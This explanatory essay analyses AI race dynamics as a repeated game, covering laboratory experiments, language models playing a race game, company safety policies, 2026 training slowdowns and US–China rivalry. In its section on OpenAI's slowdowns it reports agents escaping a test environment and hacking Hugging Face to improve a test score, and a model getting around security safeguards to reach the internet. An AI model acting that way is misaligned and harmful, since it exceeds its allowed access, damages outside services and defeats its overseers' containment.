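Cooperating cost a player some amount and gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times that amount. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. When one move in eight was reversed, people cooperated 32% of the time at the lowest ratio, where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and between 49% and 61% of the time at the higher ratios, where it could.

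The following results are for the highest ratio, with different rates of error.

| Moves reversed | Cooperated overall | Cooperated just after the partner's first defection | Resumed cooperating after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

When mistakes were possible, people became slower to retaliate and quicker to forgive. Many waited for two or three defections before responding, and some wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first was an error. When one move in 16 was reversed, they cooperated as much as when there were no errors. Tit-for-tat works poorly when moves can be mistakes, and would have done worse. According to FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, another team successfully replicated the study in 2016.

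A partner can exploit this kind of patience by defecting every other round against someone who retaliates only after two defections in a row. In the laboratory, ignoring one defection cost only a few cents, and everyone knew exactly how often errors occurred. An AI company that ignored the first sign of racing might fall behind and be unable to catch up. Companies may therefore overlook a rival's minor breach, such as a late safety report, but the experiment is weak evidence that they would overlook a large secret training run.

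Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that, at the three higher ratios and with one move in eight reversed, 14% to 23% of players always defected, even though cooperative strategies earned more. If one person in six plays this way, a random group of five includes at least one such player about 60% of the time. AI companies aren't random draws from a student population, but even a small minority of defectors can be a problem when everyone has to take part.

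### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, adds a race to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, both simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The company that had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, and a tie gave each company 50.

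Racing also created a risk, for the winner only, of a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had raced, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a company that raced in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything if it won.

Each round on its own is a deadlock, but the whole race can be a different game. If each company makes one choice and keeps to it, the expected payoffs are:

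| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two companies that always race earn slightly more than two that never race. At 60% the racing companies earn less than half as much as the others, and at 90% barely a ninth. None of these three games is a prisoner's dilemma, which would need a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%.

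Companies that can change their minds each round may also be tempted to race just once. In a nine-round race at the 90% setting, a company that does this against a rival that never races wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it. Never racing, whatever the rival does, is therefore never a stable strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that holding back at first and then copying the rival is an equilibrium at 90%, but not at 10% or 60%.

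One study recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from the second round onwards. On average, participants raced 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data: people would race less at 90% than at 60%, and how often a person raced would be related to their willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles. The data supported neither prediction.

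The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members raced more than the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for nationality and the course of each race. About 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as in the risk they faced.

People raced in more than half of the rounds at 90% risk, even though two companies that always raced could expect 6.8 points instead of 59. Knowing about a severe risk was evidently not enough to stop them. But each person played only one race, and in the pooled laboratory data, beginners also respond weakly to incentives in ordinary repeated games. People who had already experienced a few setbacks might have raced much less.

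### Following a rival, or falling behind?

Having found no support for their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Two of them suggest that people respond to the state of the race:

- **The rival's last move.** People were more likely to race if the rival had just raced, with a coefficient of 0.607. Someone with an even chance of racing after a rival's restraint would have about a 65% chance after the rival had raced.
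- **Position in the race.** People were less likely to race when they were ahead, with a coefficient of −0.296 per step. A one-step lead would reduce an even chance to about 43%.

The first result applies to players who had just held back, and the second to pairs in which both players had just done so. Among players who had just raced while their rival held back, those further ahead were slightly more likely to race again. The effect of position was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis excluded each player's first move. This evidence is too weak to conclude that falling behind drives unsafe development.

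The effect of the rival's move is better supported, but its size is uncertain. The coefficient falls from 0.607 to 0.282 and narrowly misses statistical significance in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs racing more than others throughout. They acknowledge that the associations do not isolate cause and effect, because each move depends on everything that came before it. Still, people copy their partners in ordinary repeated dilemmas, so they probably do so here too.

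Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the racing was due to competition. Some people may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in each round.

The experiment's design also limits how well it applies to AI companies. The danger is private, so a company that comes second is safe, and at the 90% setting a company can even benefit from deliberately staying half a step behind a reckless rival. Staying behind would not protect anyone from a global catastrophe, so the experiment is a better model of risks that fall mainly on the company responsible, such as a ruinous lawsuit after a careless launch.

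The stakes were also small. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn at most £5 more. They decided alone, within two minutes, and could not talk to their competitor. An executive has advisers and weeks to think, can call a rival, and may have a career and a fortune at risk. These differences could make companies race more or less often than the participants did, so the 56% doesn't show how often companies would race. The tendency to answer racing with racing is more likely to carry over, because in theory a developer that has lost confidence in its rival also has good reason to race.

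### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of them raced at each level of risk, alongside the human averages.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
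| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The three Gemini models raced less as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no such trend. Two larger Anthropic models raced less than people did. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 raced 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people.

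Claude Opus 5 almost always raced at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. It raced 33% of the time on average, so it can hardly have raced at 60% risk either. Two players who do this get close to the best joint result at every level of risk, because they race in the deadlock and hold back in the two stag hunts. But a model that plays a copy of itself is likely to meet a rival that makes the same choice, so the results do not show how Claude Opus 5 would treat a rival that raced at 60% risk.

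Pham and colleagues also sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's races fell into three. GPT-5.4 nano raced about as often as people on average, but used a different mix of strategies. Simulating a race with copies of one model will therefore leave out much of the variety that makes it hard for people to trust each other.

When a short instruction described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the rate of racing rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's rate of racing under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a lasting disposition. Among people, by contrast, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to racing.

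The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game then altered the model's play when P stood for Safe but not when Q did, though the choice of letter should make no difference to a player that understands the rules. Pham and colleagues did not run this test on the seven models whose play they compared with people's, and larger models may well do better.

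They also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5 nano raced 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano raced 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These results only weakly test the prediction that more companies make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs and prompt length changed along with the number of companies.

For now, we can learn more from these results about how to test AI models than about how AI companies behave. The results would matter more if companies let models decide how fast to develop new systems, or relied heavily on their advice. In that case, the wording of a company's instructions to the models could matter as much as the incentives the company faced.

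### Role-playing the race

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise, includes negotiation, domestic politics and the difference between a company and a government, which small games leave out. At least four players or teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Microsoft, and decide what to research and how to deal with one another as AI advances. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions", according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

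*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and their governments were hard to align.

The last of these observations is the most useful addition to the laboratory evidence. A two-player experiment treats "the United States" or "an AI company" as a single player, but in the game a government may want restraint from a company that wants to race, or the reverse. Decision-makers who play the game are also closer than online participants earning a few pounds to the people who would have to make the real choice.

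The other two observations are weaker evidence than they look. The designers built the game around conditions that resemble a race, and one of their aims was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who know this may expect a race to go wrong and act accordingly. The findings also rest on what the organisers noticed, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues were describing a game that some of them had helped create. Such exercises can reveal moves and conflicts that a simple model leaves out, but they cannot show how likely a real race is to end in disaster or whether a particular treaty would prevent it. To test a treaty, the organisers could include inspectors in a randomly chosen half of the games. Forty-three games would be enough to detect a large effect.

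## Have AI companies held back, and have rivals followed?

In laboratory games, hardly anyone cooperates unconditionally, and AI companies do not promise to either. Anthropic has made parts of its safety policy depend on what rivals do. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work and asked others to do the same. If AI development is a repeated game, these actions are moves in it. How much we can learn from each move depends on what the company gave up, whether rivals could see the move, and whether any of them responded.

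### From a promise to pause to a promise to match

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic’s policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

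Anthropic's promise always allowed exceptions. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. Under the second, it could lower its safeguards whenever a rival had passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

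Anthropic now keeps two lists of safety measures. The first contains measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The second contains stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. Anthropic commits to these only when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

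| Version | Anthropic starts with | It changes course if |
|---|---|---|
| First (2023) | Strong safeguards | A reckless developer creates an extreme emergency |
| Second (2024) | Strong safeguards | A rival nears a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Third (2026) | More modest safeguards | Rivals adopt stronger ones, or Anthropic has a clear lead |

The old exit was a weak threat because a rival that cared little about Anthropic's safeguards lost little when Anthropic abandoned them. The new clause is a matching promise. Taken at face value, it describes a stag hunt, in which Anthropic would rather race than hold back alone (P > S) but would rather hold back if everyone else does (R > T). But a company with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promise at little risk if it expected the others never to hold back.

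Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it can say there that the risk is too high and still continue. Rivals therefore learn more about the risks but can rely less on Anthropic to hold back.

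### Who goes first?

Game theorists call it *suspicious tit-for-tat* when a player starts by racing and then copies its rival's last move. Anthropic's clause works similarly for the measures on its second list. One such player is harmless if its rival is willing to hold back first. But two of them race forever, although each would hold back if the other did. With the usual payoffs and a δ of 0.8, they get 5 each, while two players who start by holding back get 15 each.

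Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If every company promised to hold back only if its rivals did, they could all be sincere and still never hold back. A clear lead would also trigger Anthropic's clause, but a lead of a few months may not be clear enough.

One developer can break the deadlock by holding back first. Suppose A holds back for two rounds, then continues only if B has joined in by the second. If B was waiting to match A, A gets 0 once and 3 in every later round, worth 12 in total. If B always races, A gets 0 twice and then 1 per round, worth 3.2. Racing from the start is worth 5 in both cases. A should therefore go first if it thinks there is at least about a one-in-five chance that B is waiting. If holding back alone is worse, with S at −1, the chance must be at least about three in eight. A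 developer that fears losing everything in those two rounds should not go first.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause, given at Davos in January, was another matching promise. The costly moves came later.

In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei later defended Anthropic's record by citing its decisions to hold Mythos back for four months and to turn away companies controlled by China. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

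OpenAI's first slowdown followed an accident. In July its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and by putting its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

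The same post contains some of the better evidence that competition, or carelessness, had left safety work undone. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which models could use tools. It estimated that extending the monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models covered. OpenAI had good reason to stress this figure after such an embarrassing incident, but the extra computing also helps explain why a developer in a hurry might have left some runs unmonitored.

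On the weekend of 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that democratic governments and industry together control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed that development should slow, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

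They were agreeing to different things. Sam Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). He accepted that shifting attention to safety would have a downside (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg rejected coordination. On 23 September, Altman argued for global standards at the United Nations Security Council (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

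That same month OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models, after one of them got around its security safeguards and gained access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports both this delay and Anthropic's own, which Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable.

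| Move in 2026 | What it cost | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos for four months | Sales it could have made | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks in the summer | Delayed research and extra computing power | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI delays training its most powerful models in September | "A real competitive cost", in its own words | A model's unauthorised access to the internet |
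| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Part of its lead, or more ground to make up | A higher standard for security and alignment |

AI companies held back in 2026, sometimes to their own disadvantage, but no company in the table gives a rival's restraint as its reason (see the last column). OpenAI slowed down because its safeguards had failed, and Amodei said that Anthropic acted on its own initiative. Danger slowing each company separately would explain these moves at least as well as rivals rewarding each other for holding back.

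### What did six weeks buy?

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models.

In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland, who reports this estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, so it can keep finding better methods and use them when the run starts.

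The 14-day wait attracted less attention but could matter more. Using AI to improve AI could accelerate progress, and the wait holds that back. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept to the wait for as long as AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. But Anthropic has so far adopted the wait only as an experiment.

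A delay that adds little safety can still signal that a company intends to hold back, provided that a company without that intention would be unlikely to delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and chips for the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose it if it were using such a public statement as cover. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a normal break between training runs.

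Whether Anthropic was really ready to start training in November affects what a rival should conclude from its six-week delay. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic would keep holding back if others joined it. Suppose a company that would keep holding back would announce such a delay 80% of the time, and one that only wanted to look careful would do so 40% of the time, because a gap in training often does it no harm. The announcement should then raise the rival's estimate to 46%. If the second kind of company would announce a delay only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 77%. An evaluator inside Anthropic who could confirm that the company had been ready in November would therefore make the delay much stronger evidence that Anthropic would keep holding back.

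### Did anyone answer?

OpenAI replied within hours with a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment.

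Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In repeated-game terms, they have described the cooperative outcome but not the monitoring or the punishment. They also cite OpenAI's September pause as evidence of good faith. The pause did happen, but it came before Anthropic's delay, so it could not have been a response to it.

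By early December no other leading company had announced a matching delay. This is weak evidence that none will, because only a few days had passed and companies decide on large training runs months apart. A rival that wanted to match the delay might have had nothing to postpone yet. A better test will come when OpenAI, Google, Meta or Musk's company is next ready to begin a large run.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have been following OpenAI. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If Anthropic knew this, waiting six weeks was less risky than it would have been a year earlier. The two slowdowns would then be related, even though neither company had rewarded the other for slowing down.

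### Other reasons to slow down

Holding back can also help a company recruit. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". According to Amodei, many of the thousands of candidates who have applied to Anthropic did so because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks those who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

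If this works as described, rivals copy the practice because it helps them hire, whatever Anthropic does next. That is good for safety, but it is ordinary competition rather than reciprocity. It probably works best for visible measures that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research, and much less well for giving up months of progress, since many of the same candidates also want to work with the best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the larger problem that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads, so it races to stay in front, which induces the others to race too. Amodei acknowledges the tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

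The stock market is a less convincing explanation. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, before Anthropic's shares began trading, and AI stocks fell that week. Altman said at the same time that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing. Amodei's earlier call makes it less likely that Anthropic was waiting until it had investors' money, although Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Martin concludes that market pressure mostly works against slowing down, even if companies' leaders sincerely want to.

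Some of what the companies ask for would help protect them from newcomers, which could be their motive. Licensed testing, resident evaluators and strong security are easier for a company worth a trillion dollars than for a start-up, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies have a selfish reason to want regulation in any case. But a limit on the most capable models first restricts whoever has built them, and gives the others time to catch up. A leader interested only in its position would ask for the expensive requirements and leave out the limit.

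Disbelief in the danger better explains why companies don't hold back when a rival does than why they do. A company that thinks the risk is small has no reason to match a rival's restraint, and good reason to welcome it. Fatalism has a similar effect. Martin describes a widespread feeling in the industry that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. People who think this may accept a slower pace, but they will not see much point in an indefinite pause. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable".

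### The law against agreements

Much of the theory about how rivals can hold back voluntarily comes from the study of cartels, which antitrust law exists to prevent. American law generally lets a company decide by itself to produce less, but it can be illegal for competitors to agree to do so. A joint promise to postpone better products looks much like such an agreement, even if its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

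On 18 September 2026, days after the chief executives had backed Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers alleged the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

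The suit can have an effect even if it fails. "We will wait if you wait" is the most useful thing a company could tell its rivals, but a lawyer would advise against saying it. Anthropic presented its November delay as its own decision and did not make it conditional on what others did. That account may simply be true, but it is also legally safer, and it does less to encourage rivals to wait too.

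Companies can still cooperate tacitly by slowing down in public and waiting to see how rivals respond. Rivals have to interpret the slowdown without discussing it, which is difficult when a delay might just be a gap in the schedule. An antitrust waiver would let companies agree on what counts as a breach and how to check for one. It would need limits, because companies that may discuss the timing of their models could easily start discussing prices.

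### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading American developers would leave out developers in China and anyone else able to build on published work. Axios lists the fear of handing them the lead among the main obstacles to a slowdown. It singles out *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because they are catching up and no single company or government can control the advanced capabilities they provide.

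Open-weight models weaken an agreement to hold back because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas a company that sells access to its model can withdraw it, restrict it or add safeguards. If the best open models are nine months behind, a promise by the leaders to withhold a dangerous capability can only delay its availability by about nine months at most, unless the open developers also hold it back. That delay can still be valuable. Anthropic could hold back Mythos for four months, for example, while others used the time to fix security flaws.

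Anthropic's matching promise is vulnerable to the same problem because it depends on what "other relevant" developers do. If that group includes every company close to the frontier, a single refusal can keep the promise from ever taking effect. Limiting the group to the closest rivals makes the promise easier to trigger but leaves Anthropic exposed to the companies left out. Anthropic will therefore have to judge how far behind a developer must be to be safely ignored.

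Developers that join a credible safety regime could gain advantages that outsiders would not get. Anthropic's policy suggests that members would not need to protect their models from each other as they would from outsiders, so they could spend less on security. This saving is modest compared with the prize for winning the race, but unlike a threat to race, it harms nobody.

Mowshowitz and Amodei both think the American lead is large enough to permit reasonable precautions. Lifland's group thinks it is far too short to make the risk very low. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If that failed, it would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. This is another case of holding back first and then matching the rival, with countries as the players.

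### Asking for a speed limit

Companies that cannot trust each other can ask a government to impose binding rules on all of them. Amodei's requests became much stronger during 2026. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to aeroplanes. It proposed that independent testers check large models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse) and that the government be able to block a release. Amodei thought stronger measures might become necessary later, but did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

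By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training and use of models as well as their release. He also proposed limiting the speed of development directly, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. During that period, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The aim is to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI builds its successor, from happening without human control.

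| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, for every improved model from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and the uncertainty is large. Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law to require, as Amodei acknowledged, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). One would expect this from a company willing to hold back a little on its own and much more if its rivals do too.

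OpenAI prefers a limit on capability and suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the scores of OpenAI's models. A shared metric would make compliance easier to check, but perplexity may be a poor proxy for danger, because later training can teach a model to use tools or write attacks without making it much better at predicting text. Publishing scores before developers have agreed on a limit could also intensify the race. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that the company will find it hard to pace the technology, and harder to get all the leading developers to agree on how to do so.

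Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than make each new model pass a test of its safeguards. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge an argument that a model is safe, but a cap requires someone to decide which computing counts as research.

Any of these laws would change the game more than another promise could. If the law required companies to wait, none would have to guess whether its American rivals would wait or discuss it with them. The law would not bind developers abroad, which is why OpenAI has also called for an international body that could slow AI development, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic planned to publish its own policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

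### What would count as reciprocity?

Reciprocity means that one company holds back because another did, and would stop holding back if the other did. Agreeing with an essay does not count, because a company gives up almost nothing by agreeing. A pause after a company's own accident does not count either, however much the company loses by it, because it would have needed to pause whatever its rivals did.

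The clearest case of a rival following Anthropic would be a company that was ready to start a large training run early in 2027, postponed it, and let an outside evaluator confirm that it had been ready. The evidence would be stronger if the company named Anthropic's delay as the reason, though antitrust law may discourage that. Adopting the 14-day wait would be a smaller step but easier to interpret, because a natural gap in a training schedule would not explain it. If Anthropic then lengthened its own wait in response, outsiders would have good evidence of a repeated game in which restraint was being rewarded.

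If a rival used the six weeks to speed up, and Anthropic responded by shortening its next delay or abandoning the 14-day wait, the companies would also be reciprocating, but by racing. If Anthropic kept waiting while its rivals took its customers, it would have shown that it was willing to hold back alone, although it has said in its policy since February that it cannot promise to do so.

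## Do the United States and China act like repeated players?

A law that slowed American developers would not bind Chinese ones, and no court can make either government keep a promise to the other. But their leaders meet often. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and they planned a fourth meeting in Miami. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in one year, in a speech covered in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Frequent meetings give each side chances to reward or punish the other, but they lead to restraint only if both sides want it and each can see what the other is doing.

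### What changes when the players are states

Falling behind costs a company money, but it may make a state fear attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how such fear can lead two states that want only safety into an arms race. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for defence look the same as weapons for attack. A peaceful state then cannot prove that it is peaceful, and it cannot safely wait to see what its rival does.

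AI clearly has the second feature, since the same data centre can help design a vaccine or a cyberattack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. Whether AI favours attackers is less certain. Some analysts fear that it could locate the submarines and mobile launchers that make nuclear retaliation possible, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. A state that wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

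Jervis also pointed out that cooperation becomes easier when a state loses less by holding back alone. In the first section's stag hunt, the payoff for holding back alone is 0, and a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If that payoff were 0.5, the threshold would fall to one in five. A country that could survive falling behind therefore needs less confidence in its rivals before it holds back.

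In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that rivals cooperate more easily when their interests overlap, they care about the future, and there are few of them. They thought that military and economic affairs differ more in how much the future matters than in their payoffs, because a surprise attack can end the game but no country can win a tariff war quickly. AI falls into both categories, since officials may think of it as an industry or as a decisive weapon.

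States also play several games at once. A state can offer a concession on trade in return for restraint on weapons, but a quarrel in one area can spoil cooperation in another. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

Finally, governments only partly control the companies that build AI. When Anthropic delayed its training run, Washington had not ordered the delay and could not promise Beijing that it would last. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that leading Chinese companies must help their government whenever it asks, but this does not mean the government plans what they do. Each government can therefore mistake a company's decision for a move by the other state.

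Verification and reciprocity worked under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, but later failed. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, as inspectors from the other side watched. Each country also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Some time after those inspections ended in 2001, the United States concluded that Russia was testing a forbidden missile. It made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, and Russia abandoned it too. By American accounts, about ten years passed between the first tests and the withdrawal. The United States could tolerate such a delay because one new type of missile barely changed the balance of power. In AI, where the leading American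 companies are months apart, a ten-year delay would make a treaty useless.

### When a lead lasts

Root applies game theory to the United States and China in a 2026 analysis for RAND. In the one-shot version, cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation can arise only when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

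The finding about repeated play seems to contradict the folk theorem, but repetition can do harm if a lead lasts. Suppose that a state which races first gets 5 in that round, as before, and then 1 + b in every later round instead of 1, where b is the value of its lasting lead. With R = 3, grim trigger now deters racing only if

δ ≥ 2/(4 − b).

If b is 1, the threshold rises from the usual 0.5 to 0.67, and if b is 2 or more, no state is patient enough. States should worry about this more than most companies do, because faster growth pays for a larger army and more research, which can extend the lead.

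Root's last result, about shared dangers, agrees with what Fudenberg and Koh found for companies, but it holds only if both governments believe the danger is real.

### Would threats of sabotage work?

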